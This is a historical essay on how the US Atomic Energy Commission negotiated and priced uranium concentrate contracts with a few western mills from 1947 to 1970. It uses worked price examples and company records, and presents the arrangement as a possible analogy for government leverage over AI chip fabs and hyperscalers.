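# The Atomic Energy Commission's contracts with uranium mills, and whether they resemble control of chip fabs or hyperscalers

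## What did a uranium mill do, and why did the AEC depend on so few of them in 1947?

From 1947 to 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, bought uranium from privately owned mills in the western states. A mill crushes uranium ore and chemically extracts the uranium as a concentrate, often called yellowcake. The AEC negotiated a separate purchase contract with each company that made it. Companies built about 32 mills to supply the agency, of which 27 were running in 1961 (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982, *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts*). There were far more mines, with about 800 producing on the Colorado Plateau alone by 1955 (Ringholz, 1994, *Uranium Mining in Utah*). The AEC could therefore affect the business of many hundreds of mines by dealing with a couple of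 dozen mills.

This pattern interests people who work on AI policy because computing has a similar one. An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running AI models. A fab is a factory that makes chips, usually to other companies' designs. A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that owns very large data centres and rents out computing. A government that wants leverage over AI could try to control the chips themselves, or work through the much smaller number of firms that make or run them. The AEC's hold over the mills may have been more like control of fabs or hyperscalers than control of chips. That depends first on what a mill did and how much of the rest of the supply chain the government already owned.

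### From ore to weapon

Uranium ore from the Colorado Plateau was mostly sandstone. The mill at Naturita, Colorado, treated 594,568 tons of ore between 1947 and 1958. Albrethsen and McGinley give the ore's average content as 0.30 percent U3O8, or uranium oxide, the unit in which the industry stated grades, deliveries and prices. A ton of that ore held about six pounds of oxide, and the mill recovered a little over four and a half. Because nearly all of the ore was waste, it made sense to extract the oxide near the mines and ship only the concentrate.

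Refineries then purified the concentrate and turned it into what the AEC called feed materials, among them uranium metal. Some of the uranium went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated out uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction and makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. The rest went to Hanford, Washington, where reactors turned uranium metal into plutonium. Either material could form the core of a bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was the centre of weapons work.

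Private owners held the early stages of uranium production. Companies and individuals worked the mines, and companies owned the mills, except for one at Monticello, Utah, that the AEC soon acquired. Industrial contractors did the refining. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the exclusive owner of fissionable material and of all facilities for producing it, except small research installations. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Natural uranium was classed separately as "source material", which private firms could own, so the public monopoly did not cover ore, concentrate or the mills.

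Even within that monopoly, companies ran the plants. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, which already operated one of the two separation plants at Oak Ridge, took over the other in May 1947, and General Electric operated Hanford. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) states that the agency operated none of its major production programmes directly. The AEC therefore hired companies at both ends of the chain, but it owned the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants and everything in them, while at a private mill it owned nothing until it bought the concentrate.

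### Carnotite and the vanadium mills

The mills that could supply the AEC in 1947 were all vanadium mills because the ore of the Colorado Plateau was largely carnotite, a yellow mineral that contains both uranium and vanadium. Steelmakers add vanadium to strengthen steel. Carnotite also holds traces of radium, which forms as uranium decays. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) reports that miners worked the same deposits for radium from about 1910 to 1926 and for vanadium from 1936. Uranium had little value in those years. *Grand Junction and the Manhattan Project*, also by Chenoweth, notes that the vanadium companies threw most of it out with the tailings, the finely ground waste from milling.

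Vanadium was also the larger part of the output by weight. Ore at Naturita averaged 1.68 percent vanadium oxide, more than five times its uranium content, and over the life of the AEC contract the mill made about five pounds of vanadium oxide for every pound of uranium oxide. Getting more uranium from carnotite therefore meant producing a good deal more vanadium, whether or not the steel industry had a use for it.

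Albrethsen and McGinley's account of the Naturita process shows why vanadium mills had discarded uranium and how they could recover it. Workers crushed the ore, ground it dry and roasted it with salt, which made the vanadium soluble in water. They then washed out the vanadium and sluiced the residue, including the uranium, into a tailings pond. To recover the uranium too, the mill replaced the water with a sodium carbonate solution, which dissolves both metals. Adding acid and boiling the solution precipitated a yellow cake of artificial carnotite, which was still about 20 percent vanadium. Heating the cake in a furnace with salt, soda ash and sawdust or fuel oil turned it into black uranium oxide, which does not dissolve in water, and a final wash removed the vanadium.

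Most of the plant needed no change. The crushers and roasters worked for either vanadium or uranium, and so did the site, which the original builders had chosen for its access to ore, water and coal. A newcomer would have had to put all of this together, and nobody had a commercial reason to do so while uranium was a waste product. The first American mill designed mainly for uranium, with vanadium as the byproduct, was the Climax Uranium Company's in Grand Junction, Colorado, which did not open until 1951.

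### The wartime arrangement

The Army had faced the same dependence during the war. Its Manhattan Engineer District, which built the atomic bomb, got most of its uranium from abroad, but its head, General Leslie Groves, insisted on a domestic effort too, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO*. In December 1942 the District surveyed nine vanadium mills on the Plateau and concluded that their tailings were the best domestic source. It then contracted with the two largest vanadium producers, United States Vanadium Corporation and Vanadium Corporation of America, and with the Metals Reserve Company, a government corporation that was buying vanadium for the war stockpile.

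Chenoweth records that the District paid in two ways. In some cases it bought a product at a price per unit. Vanadium Corporation of America sold it a sludge from Naturita that was 45 to 50 percent uranium oxide, and U.S. Vanadium built a sludge plant at Uravan, Colorado, at its own expense. In other cases the government paid for the plant and hired U.S. Vanadium to build and run it for its costs plus a fixed fee. It did this for a second sludge plant at Uravan, another at Durango, and a small refinery at Grand Junction that took the sludge from both. The feed was tailings from current operations and old heaps, including heaps the District bought from other mills.

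Companies in the East refined the sludge further. Sludge from U.S. Vanadium's own plant went to Linde Air Products at Tonawanda, New York, and sludge from Naturita went to the Vitro Manufacturing Company at Canonsburg, Pennsylvania. Linde and U.S. Vanadium were both subsidiaries of Union Carbide and Carbon, which was also a main contractor at Oak Ridge, so one corporate group took part in three successive stages of the chain.

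Second Lieutenant Philip Leahy, whom the Army sent to oversee the work, arrived in Grand Junction in March 1943 with orders to contact the general manager of U.S. Vanadium. Leahy learned from the general manager what the Army and the company were going to build, but he did not learn what the uranium was for until after the bombing of Japan.

Chenoweth, citing the District's official history, reports that it had acquired 2,698,000 pounds of uranium oxide from the Plateau by the end of 1946. U.S. Vanadium accounted for about 66 percent of this and Vanadium Corporation of America for another 17 percent. Foreign supply was even more concentrated. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo provided nearly 14 million pounds, almost three-quarters of the District's total foreign and domestic supply, and the Eldorado mine in northern Canada provided nearly 2.3 million, about 12 percent of the total.

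The recorded prices probably make domestic uranium look cheaper than it was. It cost an average of 77 cents a pound, against about $1.39 for Congolese uranium and $2.23 for Canadian. But the Atomic Heritage Foundation calls the domestic programme small and expensive, and the recorded price may well leave out what the government spent on its own sludge plants and refinery. The accounts list uranium from U.S. Vanadium, which ran those plants, at 53 cents a pound, and uranium from Vanadium Corporation of America, which sold finished sludge from its own mill, at $1.51. Tailings were also an unusually cheap feed, because mining and crushing the ore had already been paid for when it was processed for vanadium. Once the government had used up the old tailings, it would need new ore to get more uranium.

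### The position at the start of 1947

When the AEC took over from the Manhattan District at midnight on 31 December 1946, the government had bought about 10,000 tons of U3O8, about 15 percent of it from domestic sources. Albrethsen and McGinley report that five vanadium plants had operated on the Plateau during the war with help from a federal incentive programme, which ended in 1944. Only one of the five was still running at the end of 1946, at half capacity. The region's 15 vanadium-uranium mines employed 55 men in total, and the region produced almost no uranium.

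The count of five presumably leaves out small mills, such as those at Gateway and Slick Rock in Colorado and Blanding in Utah, whose tailings the District had bought. Of the five larger plants, U.S. Vanadium owned those at Uravan, Rifle and Durango, having bought Durango from the government in 1944. Vanadium Corporation of America owned Naturita, and the government owned Monticello, which was idle.

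The government caused some of the shortage itself. After the war, the Manhattan District dismantled its facilities for treating tailings, and officials declared the government's vanadium plants surplus, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). Private owners cut back or stopped production at about the same time. Without war orders for vanadium or an open market for uranium, they had little reason to continue.

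A secret wartime survey by the Union Mines Development Corporation, which Union Carbide had set up for the Army, estimated that the better grades of ore on the Plateau held about 16.5 million pounds of uranium oxide, nearly as much as the Manhattan Project had obtained from all sources. The AEC later published a much lower figure for 1947, 4.4 million pounds, apparently because it counted only the better-proven ore. Both figures are incomplete. Chenoweth writes that Vanadium Corporation of America refused to let geologists from a competitor's affiliate into its mines, so the survey calculated no reserves for the company's properties.

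The country lacked a cheap way to extract uranium from its ore. In December 1949 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, recalled the "uncertainty of two years ago" over supply, in remarks that the New Zealand Press Association carried as *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*. The dispatch attributed the country's past dependence on richer foreign ore to the high cost of processing the Plateau's ores.

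The 1946 Act gave the AEC wide authority over uranium once it was mined. Nobody could transfer, receive or export more than trivial quantities of source material without a licence from the agency, and the AEC had detailed regulations in force by 31 March 1947. Congress also directed it to buy, requisition or condemn whatever supplies it needed, with just compensation for anything it took. The AEC could guarantee prices in advance. If it certified that national security required it, the agency could also skip the usual advertising for bids and negotiate contracts with one company at a time. The Act reserved uranium deposits on public land to the United States, subject to existing claims.

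The AEC could have used those powers to try to take over the mills, but it chose to buy from them. It told Congress early in 1948 that "competitive private industry, under the stimulus of profits" would develop new reserves best, and that it meant to limit direct government production as far as possible. It also did the rest of its work mainly through contracts with private industry, according to its *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress*. The argument about competition suits the mines better than the mills, however. Thousands of people can compete at prospecting, but two companies owned every large mill on the Plateau that was not already in government hands. For milling, the practical case was probably stronger, because these companies had the plants, the staff who knew the chemistry, and in many cases the ore.

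The mills had only one buyer, which economists call a monopsony. Albrethsen and McGinley use the term for the early years of the programme, and it fits closely. The law barred private sales of concentrate until May 1958, and none took place until 1966. A monopsonist can usually hold prices down by buying less, but the AEC was desperately short of uranium for weapons and needed the mills to produce more. The companies could still sell vanadium to steelmakers and discard the uranium with the tailings, as they had before the war, but that business earned little in the late 1940s. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the only plants operating in February 1948 were those that government purchases of vanadium and uranium kept open.

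## How did the AEC write and price a contract with a mill?

The AEC had a published price list for ore but none for concentrate until 1962. When planning the domestic programme, it considered paying every mill the same price but rejected the idea because it could not forecast what different mills would cost to run or how quickly their owners would need to write off the plant. It negotiated with each company instead. Albrethsen and McGinley record that the average price it paid to individual mills ranged from $7.49 to $15.01 per pound of U3O8.

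### From proposal to contract

A company that wanted to sell concentrate first sent the AEC a detailed proposal. The agency's Grand Junction office expected applicants to have investigated the ore supply, possible sites and processing methods, and to have estimated the cost of building and running a mill for their particular ore. To pass review, the company needed an adequate ore supply, technical capability and financial responsibility.

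The ore test became stricter as uranium became less scarce. Jesse Johnson, the AEC's director of raw materials, said in February 1957 that during the shortage the agency had often signed contracts for mills with only five years of known ore, sometimes less, on the chance that more would be found. By 1957 it wanted enough ore near a new mill to keep it running at least through 1966. The ore also had to be "amenable", meaning that the proposed process could extract its uranium economically. The AEC also reviewed the plant's design and the company's management. The financial test mattered because the company had to pay for construction. Private money financed all the new mills and expansions of the mid-1950s, according to the *Twentieth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956).

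Once a proposal passed, the AEC and the company negotiated a contract to build and operate a plant of a stated capacity, in tons of ore per day. The mills running or planned in 1956 ranged from 200 tons a day to more than 2,000. Negotiations usually took about six months. The Grand Junction manager conducted them but could sign only after officials in Washington approved the terms. The parties signed before construction started.

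The Dawn Mining Company's contract is typical. Dawn worked the Midnight mine on the Spokane Indian Reservation in Washington State. It hired a metallurgist in 1955, opened talks with Grand Junction around the end of that year, and submitted its formal proposal in April 1956. The parties signed on 8 August. Dawn had 12 months to build a mill that would treat 400 tons of ore a day, and the concentrate had to contain at least 75 percent U3O8. Dawn also had to reserve a quarter of the mill's capacity for independent producers, the miners who owned no mill. Most other contracts had a similar clause.

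### Term, quantity and delivery

Contracts initially ran for five years or more, so that the company could recover the cost of the plant while the AEC was still obliged to buy. The AEC could not cancel on its own initiative, which mattered because the company had only one legal customer and a uranium mill had little other use. But contracts negotiated before May 1956 all ended on 31 March 1962, when the AEC's guarantee of ore prices was due to expire, so companies that opened mills later had less time to recover their costs.

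Until May 1958, every contract required the mill to deliver its entire output to the AEC, up to the yearly maximum the AEC had agreed to buy. Because nobody else could legally buy the surplus, the maximum effectively limited production. Northwest Uranium Mines, which held low-grade ore near Dawn's, ran into this limit in 1957 when it tried to sell a partly processed slurry to Dawn and to the Vitro Uranium Company, which ran a mill in Salt Lake City. Both mills indicated they might take the material if the AEC raised the quantity in their contracts.

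On 8 May 1958 the AEC announced that producers could sell ore and concentrate privately, in the United States or abroad, for peaceful uses. Sales still needed an AEC licence, and a mill already under contract needed an amendment to release any of its output. Until April 1962 it also needed advance written authorisation. After that, a mill could sell any licensed buyer whatever it produced above the AEC's purchase obligation.

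The change had no immediate effect because hardly anyone else needed uranium. *Atomic Energy* (Scott and Heppenstall, 1958), a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites a former AEC official's estimate that all nuclear power plants in the non-communist world would use 15,000 to 20,000 tons of uranium oxide over the next ten years. Mills in the same countries were expected to be producing 40,000 tons a year before 1959.

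The AEC paid according to how much uranium a shipment contained. It weighed and sampled each lot of concentrate. The AEC and the company then separately analysed a representative sample and exchanged results to determine the "settlement" pounds, the amount the AEC paid for. Albrethsen and McGinley note that this figure sometimes differed from what the mill had reported shipping.

The AEC published a fuller procedure for ore delivered to its own depot at Monticello, Utah. The buyer divided each final sample into four parts, kept one, gave one to the seller, and held two in case of a dispute. If the buyer's and seller's assays disagreed, an umpire from an approved list made a third. The umpire's result was final if it fell between the other two; otherwise, the assay closer to it prevailed. The party whose assay was further from the umpire's result paid the umpire.

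### The ore price schedule

The AEC and the company negotiated the price of concentrate, but they took its largest component, the cost of the ore, from Domestic Uranium Program Circular 5, the AEC's schedule of guaranteed minimum ore prices. The AEC issued the circular in February 1949 and revised it in March 1951, and the revised version remained in force until 31 March 1962. For ore containing 0.20 percent U3O8 or more, it guaranteed a base price of $3.50 per pound of U3O8 in the ore, as *Uranium Hints For The Prospector And Miner* explains. Several other payments were added to this base price.

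| Payment under the revised Circular 5 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ore below 0.10 percent U3O8 | Nothing |
| Ore of 0.20 percent or more, base price | $3.50 per pound of U3O8 |
| Premium on each pound above 4 pounds per ton | $0.75 |
| Further premium on each pound above 10 pounds per ton | $0.25 |
| Development allowance, to help pay for finding more ore | $0.50 per pound of U3O8 |
| Haulage allowance | 6 cents per ton-mile, up to 100 miles |
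| Vanadium oxide, up to 10 pounds for each pound of U3O8 | $0.31 per pound |

The original schedule, as reprinted in a newspaper column by Bryant, set the premium above four pounds per ton at 25 cents, a third of the later rate.

Circular 5 formally covered only carnotite and roscoelite, the vanadium-bearing ores of the Colorado Plateau, and only deliveries to Monticello. But the AEC wanted ore prices to be as uniform as possible across the West, so it used the circular's prices in mill contracts almost everywhere, with the lignite deposits of North Dakota as an exception. Prices still varied at some of the AEC's own buying stations, where it deducted money for ore with too much lime, added a payment for copper, or dropped the payment for vanadium. Scott and Heppenstall report that the terms it negotiated for ores outside the circular were often said to be less attractive.

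The AEC also applied the schedule to a mill's own ore. Johnson explained in 1950 that negotiators could treat every mill as a "custom" mill, one that buys ore from others, even if one company owned both the mill and the mines. A company that mined its own ore for less than the Circular 5 price therefore received the full ore allowance in its concentrate price.

### The price formula

Albrethsen and McGinley list what the negotiators took into account: ore cost, the average distance the ore had to travel, the estimated cost of milling, amortization of the plant, metallurgical losses and profit. Amortization is the share of the construction cost that the owner recovers from each ton or pound. Metallurgical losses are the uranium that the process fails to extract. Put together, these items amount to a simple formula:

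**price per pound = (ore + haulage + milling + amortization + profit, per ton of ore) ÷ (pounds of U3O8 in a ton × share recovered)**

Once the AEC and the company had agreed on the average grade of the ore, the schedule determined the ore cost. Most of the rest was negotiable. The AEC did not have to rely entirely on the companies' figures, because from 1955 to 1958 it ran a pilot plant at Grand Junction that tested new processes and supplied engineering and cost data for the negotiations.

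A hypothetical mill costs $2.1 million to build and can treat 400 tons of ore a day for 350 days a year. Its ore has Naturita's average grade of 0.30 percent, or 6 pounds of U3O8 per short ton. The mill recovers 80 percent of that, so it sells 4.8 pounds from each ton. It neither recovers vanadium nor pays for it. Over five years it would treat 700,000 tons, so each ton would have to contribute $3.00 to the cost of the plant.

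| Item | Basis | Per ton of ore |
|---|---|---|
| Base price, 6 pounds at $3.50 | Circular 5 | $21.00 |
| Premium, 2 pounds at $0.75 | Circular 5 | $1.50 |
| Development allowance, 6 pounds at $0.50 | Circular 5 | $3.00 |
| Haulage, 50 miles at 6 cents | Circular 5 rate, assumed distance | $3.00 |
| Milling | Assumed | $7.50 |
| Amortization over five years | Assumed | $3.00 |
| Profit | Assumed | $2.50 |
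| **Total** | | **$41.50** |

Dividing $41.50 by 4.8 pounds gives a price of about $8.65 a pound. Ore accounts for $25.50 of the total, or 61 percent, before haulage. The AEC had therefore fixed that share of the price by publishing Circular 5, and would have bargained with this mill over the rest.

The assumed milling and construction costs are close to those Northwest Uranium Mines gave in 1957, after failing to sell its slurry and proposing its own 400-ton mill. It expected direct milling costs of $7.17 a ton and a plant costing about $1.8 million, plus roughly $300,000 for equipment to make high-grade concentrate. But Northwest asked for $10.46 a pound because its ore averaged only 0.124 percent and would yield about 2 pounds per ton. Amortization of $3.00 a ton came to $1.50 a pound for Northwest, whereas it would come to about 63 cents a pound for the hypothetical mill.

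The Grand Junction manager, Allan Jones, told Northwest that its price was one of the most reasonable he had seen, but that the AEC was now aiming for $8. Five weeks later the AEC announced that it no longer wanted to expand production, and Northwest never got a contract.

Grade affects the price even among ordinary ores. Most contracts assumed an average grade between 0.24 and 0.27 percent, while Dawn's assumed 0.19, one of the lowest. If the hypothetical mill's ore were 0.25 percent, each ton would cost $20.75 to buy instead of $25.50, but it would yield only 4 pounds of product. The price would rise to about $9.19 a pound because the other costs would be spread over fewer pounds.

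Recovery affects the price more than the amortization period does. The table shows the formula's price for the original 0.30 percent ore, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of uranium recovered | Plant paid off in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $10.36 | $9.88 | $9.52 |
| 80 percent | $9.06 | $8.65 | $8.33 |
| 90 percent | $8.06 | $7.69 | $7.41 |

Raising recovery from 80 to 90 percent lowers the price by 96 cents, because the mill gets more product from ore it has already bought, hauled and crushed. Extending the amortization period from five years to ten lowers it by only 32 cents, and the actual saving would be smaller because these figures leave out interest.

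The parties agreed on the price before the mill ran, so they had to estimate recovery in advance. If they assumed 80 percent and the mill achieved 90, it would sell 5.4 pounds per ton of ore instead of 4.8, at $8.65 a pound. That would bring in an extra $5.19 a ton, about twice the profit built into the price, as long as the mill stayed within its yearly maximum. A mill that recovered less than estimated would lose revenue at the same rate.

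### The vanadium guarantee

Many of the early mills had to account for vanadium, because their output of it rose with their output of uranium. If steelmakers did not want the extra vanadium, a mill would have to stockpile it, throw it away or slow down.

A ton of Naturita's average ore held nearly 34 pounds of vanadium oxide, for which a mill would have paid the miner about $10.40 at the revised Circular 5 rate. The mill would have recovered about 23 pounds of it. Without a buyer for the recovered oxide, the mill's uranium revenue alone would have had to cover the vanadium payment and the cost of the roasting and washing that extracted the vanadium.

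The AEC solved this by guaranteeing in its contracts with vanadium producers that it would buy vanadium oxide, within limits, at a fixed $0.98475 a pound whenever the commercial market could not buy all the vanadium the mills produced. At that price, the vanadium from a ton of Naturita ore was worth about $23. The guarantee let the mills run at full capacity for uranium regardless of demand from the steel industry.

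Between 1949 and June 1959 the AEC bought 28,615,775 pounds of vanadium oxide from six mills. At the guaranteed price this comes to about $28 million, less than one percent of what it spent on domestic uranium concentrate over the whole programme. Most of the vanadium went into the government's stockpile of strategic metals. Albrethsen and McGinley write that the government eventually sold all of it by competitive bidding, for somewhat more than the AEC had paid. The guarantee turned out to be a cheap way to get more uranium, although nobody could have counted on that when the AEC first offered it.

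At some mills vanadium was not worth recovering. In some of these cases the AEC reimbursed the mill for the vanadium in the ore at Circular 5 prices and let it be discarded with the tailings. For ore as rich in vanadium as Naturita's, this would add more than $2 to the price of a pound of uranium at 80 percent recovery, which is one reason prices could vary so much between contracts.

### A flat price from 1962

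On 24 May 1956, nearly six years before Circular 5 was due to expire, the AEC announced its replacement. From 1 April 1962 to the end of 1966, it would pay a flat $8 per pound of U3O8 in concentrate, whichever mill had made it. It would stop buying ore and guaranteeing ore prices, and it made no commitment to buy vanadium after March 1962. Mills would only have to pay independent producers "reasonable" prices. The AEC also reserved the right to limit its purchases from any one mining property to 500 tons of U3O8 a year and to pay less than $8 for any excess it chose to buy. It based the $8 price on its study of existing contracts, known sources of supply and estimated production costs.

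Scott and Heppenstall interpret the new programme as a compromise. The AEC wanted to keep the industry alive until power companies needed uranium, but also to prepare miners for a market in which the government no longer guaranteed the price of their ore. It expected concentrate, rather than ore, to be the main commodity in that market, so it thought it more realistic to guarantee the price of concentrate.

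A panel appointed by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended guaranteeing producers a tonnage instead of a price. The AEC objected that this would not assure individual producers of a sale, and that the plan would require a system for dividing the tonnage among them. But in November 1958, fearing overproduction, the AEC adopted such a system itself. It withdrew the open-ended guarantee and limited its 1962–66 purchases to quantities allocated to individual mining properties, though it kept the price at $8.

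A flat price was a problem for mills that their owners had not yet paid off. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that contracts negotiated before April 1962 could spread a mill's cost over at least five years, extending past that date, and add an amortization factor to the $8. If the hypothetical mill had opened in April 1959, it would have recovered three-fifths of its $2.1 million by the end of March 1962. An extra 62.5 cents a pound for two more years would have covered the remaining $840,000. Only a few contracts ended up needing such an addition.

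After the change, the price most mills received no longer depended on their own costs. At $8 a pound, the hypothetical mill would earn $38.40 from each ton of ore. After haulage, milling and the same profit, it would have $25.40 left to pay for the ore, almost exactly the Circular 5 price of $25.50. If it still had to pay $3.00 a ton for the plant, it would have only $22.40. The close match with Circular 5 partly reflects the assumed costs, but it suggests that $8 was a workable price for a mill with average ore and a paid-off plant. A mill with poor ore or low recovery would have had to accept less profit or pay miners less, which the schedule no longer prevented.

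### The price for 1969 and 1970

By 1962 the AEC had more uranium on order than it needed, and it could see that commercial demand would not support the industry when its purchases ended in 1966. That November it offered the mills a "stretch-out". A company could postpone part of its 1963–66 deliveries until 1967 and 1968, still at $8. In return, the AEC would buy an equal additional amount in 1969 and 1970. Some companies declined, and negotiations with the rest lasted until November 1965 and produced eleven contracts.

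The AEC paid less for the extra uranium and again tied the price to each company's costs. Auditors would work out the average cost of mining and milling a pound of U3O8 between 1963 and 1968, counting only the costs the AEC allowed. The price for 1969 and 1970 was 85 percent of that cost plus $1.60, with a maximum of $6.70.

Under the stretch-out formula, a company with allowable costs of $4 a pound would receive $5.00, a margin of $1.00. With costs of $5 it would receive $5.85, a margin of 85 cents. At costs of $6 the price reached its maximum of $6.70, leaving 70 cents, and a company whose costs were above $6.70 would lose money on every pound. Under the pre-1962 contracts, higher estimated costs had meant a higher price. The stretch-out formula also gave a high-cost company more per pound than a low-cost one, but left it a smaller margin. The formula applied only to concentrate from properties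 that the mill company controlled. For concentrate from independent producers' ore, the AEC paid $6.70 whatever the cost.

These contracts also let the companies build up a private business. The companies could produce more than the AEC had agreed to buy, and could sell the rest to any licensed customer except one who planned to resell it to the AEC.

### What the AEC paid

The AEC paid an average of $7.14 a pound in fiscal 1948 (July 1947 to June 1948), the first full fiscal year after it signed its first contract with a mill. The average peaked at $12.35 in fiscal 1953. Part of the increase probably came from new construction, since the mills of 1948 were existing vanadium plants and later ones had to recover their building costs within a few years. The more generous ore premiums of 1951 would also have raised prices.

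Prices had fallen by the time AEC purchases peaked at 17,646 tons of U3O8 in fiscal 1961, shortly before the flat price took effect. The lowest average price, $5.54 a pound, came in fiscal 1971, which for the AEC covered only the last six months of 1970. Under the stretch-out formula, that price corresponds to allowable costs of about $4.64 a pound.

Over the whole programme the AEC bought 348,818,438 pounds of U3O8 in domestic concentrate for $2,979,390,249. Albrethsen and McGinley calculate a weighted average of $8.52 a pound for the mills and other plants they list individually. None of these prices is adjusted for inflation, so the fall after 1953 was steeper in real terms.

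## Which companies held the contracts, and how concentrated was milling?

Until June 1951, the AEC bought all its privately milled concentrate from two companies, Vanadium Corporation of America and U.S. Vanadium, a Union Carbide subsidiary. Ten years later, 27 private mills were running, and most of their owners came from outside the Plateau's vanadium business. Over the whole programme, the two original suppliers provided about 18 percent of the uranium, according to the mill-by-mill records of Albrethsen and McGinley.

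### Naturita and Rifle

The AEC's first purchase contract was with Vanadium Corporation of America, for the mill at Naturita. Albrethsen and McGinley date the signing to 28 May 1947 in their summary of the programme, but to 28 August, with effect from 20 May, in their entry on the mill. The AEC and the company may have begun under a preliminary agreement and completed the full contract that summer, since the mill was producing for the AEC from May. It made its first delivery in October.

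The second contract, of 2 October 1947, was with U.S. Vanadium for its mill at Rifle, Colorado. The company altered the mill, which dated from 1924 and had closed in 1946, to recover uranium as well as vanadium. Workers still roasted the ore and washed out the vanadium, but then treated the residue with acid, some of it captured from the roaster gases, and recovered uranium from the solution. Over the next ten years Rifle recovered 85 percent of the uranium in its feed, compared with 77 percent at Naturita.

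These first contracts were much shorter than later ones, which usually ran for five years or more. The Rifle contract ran for less than nine months and the Naturita contract for a little over two years, although the AEC renewed or replaced both. The companies had no new mills to pay off, which probably made short contracts acceptable to them.

In fiscal 1948 the AEC bought 231,903 pounds of U3O8, 52 percent from the Rifle mill and 48 percent from Naturita. It paid $9.00 a pound at Rifle. Subtracting those payments from its total spending leaves about $5.12 a pound for Naturita, which matches the lowest yearly average in that mill's record. The cost of reopening and altering Rifle may explain part of the price difference, since Naturita had already sold uranium to the Army during the war. The next year the same two mills delivered slightly less, 230,455 pounds.

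### The Durango transfer

Only one of U.S. Vanadium's three large plants, Rifle, was running. One of the idle ones was at Durango, Colorado, where the American Smelting and Refining Company had built a lead smelter. Early in the war the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government agency, acquired the smelter and hired U.S. Vanadium to convert it to vanadium production and run it. U.S. Vanadium bought the plant in 1944 and closed it in August 1945.

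The AEC bought the Durango plant back from U.S. Vanadium and leased it to the company's rival, Vanadium Corporation of America. The lease accompanied a purchase contract that took effect on 8 October 1948 and initially ran until 30 June 1953. Vanadium Corporation exercised its option to buy the plant when that term ended, which was the government's second sale of the plant in nine years.

The transfer left each company with two of the large Plateau mills. Vanadium Corporation could start work without first buying a plant. The AEC kept title until the initial term ended, so it could presumably have brought in another operator if the company had failed to deliver.

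Albrethsen and McGinley give no reason for the transfer. The AEC may have wanted to avoid depending too heavily on one company, or U.S. Vanadium may not have wanted to run the plant. Either way, the AEC got another mill without building one. Durango reopened in March 1949 and eventually sold the AEC nearly three times as much uranium as Naturita.

Vanadium Corporation also ran a pilot plant at White Canyon, Utah, for ores that contained copper as well as uranium. The company and the AEC signed the contract for this plant in May 1949 but backdated it to 8 October 1948, the day the Durango contract took effect. The two contracts also had the same initial end date, so the parties may have negotiated them together. The plant treated only about 20 tons of ore a day and recovered 57 percent of the uranium. The AEC paid an average of $13.93 a pound for its concentrate, and the company closed the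 plant in December 1953.

### Uravan and Climax

U.S. Vanadium's other idle plant was at Uravan. The company signed a contract for it on 13 April 1949, and by 1950 the mill could treat about 500 tons of ore a day. In 1955 the company doubled the capacity by adding a plant on the canyon rim. The new plant dissolved the uranium and vanadium in hot acid, and the solution ran downhill to the old mill, where workers separated the two metals.

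Uravan was a company town. *Sprawling USV Mill at Uravan Gets Ore from All Mesa Area*, an undated newspaper article, reports that 600 or 700 of its residents were U.S. Vanadium employees and their families, and that the company owned every community building except the school. The company had about 50 agreements with contractors who worked its mines, and it bought ore from about 90 independent miners. It spent about $8 million on the Plateau in the year before the article, not counting what it paid for ore.

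The Climax Uranium Company, the first newcomer, signed a contract on 10 July 1950. Its mill, built on the site of a disused sugar beet factory in Grand Junction, was the first in the country designed mainly for uranium.

The older mills roasted all their ore. Climax ground its ore and separated the coarse sand from the fine particles, called slimes, which made up only 30 to 40 percent of the weight but held about 70 percent of the metal. Climax roasted only the slimes, which cut the tonnage going through the roaster by about two-thirds. It dissolved the uranium with acid.

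Climax also tried a new way of recovering the uranium from the acid, precipitating it as a phosphate. The product contained too much phosphate and too little uranium, so in 1956 the company switched to solvent extraction, which uses an organic liquid to draw the uranium out of the acid. During its AEC contracts, the mill recovered 93 percent of the uranium in its ore and 70 percent of the vanadium. It still made more than three and a half pounds of vanadium oxide for every pound of uranium oxide, because it treated the same kind of ore as neighbouring mills.

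The table gives the record of the early mills, along with the mill that Union Carbide built to replace its old one at Rifle.

| Mill and first company | First contract | Capacity, tons of ore a day | Pounds of U3O8 sold to the AEC | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturita, Vanadium Corporation | May or August 1947 | 50–100 at first, 325 in 1956 | 2,775,842 | $10.45 |
| Rifle (old mill), U.S. Vanadium | October 1947 | About 200 (average rate) | 4,274,976 | $11.31 |
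| Durango, Vanadium Corporation | October 1948 | 175 in 1949, 750 by 1958 | 7,851,425 | $9.77 |
| Uravan, U.S. Vanadium | April 1949 | 500 in 1950, 1,000 from 1955 | 23,857,710 | $9.34 |
| Grand Junction, Climax | July 1950 | 100 in 1951, 500 from 1955 | 9,425,891 | $9.35 |
| Rifle (new mill), Union Carbide | June 1956 | 400 in 1958 | 11,704,588 | $8.73 |

The average prices do not show which companies bargained best, because they also depend on when each mill was selling. Naturita and the old Rifle mill closed in early 1958, before the flat $8 price took effect in April 1962 and before the still lower prices of 1969 and 1970.

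The three companies also received most of the money the AEC spent on surplus vanadium. Union Carbide's mills accounted for 49 percent of the total, Vanadium Corporation's for 31 percent and Climax's for 11 percent. Steelmakers and other commercial buyers remained a larger market for vanadium than the AEC. The Uravan contract allowed Union Carbide to deliver up to 28.35 million pounds of vanadium oxide, but the company delivered only 9.7 million.

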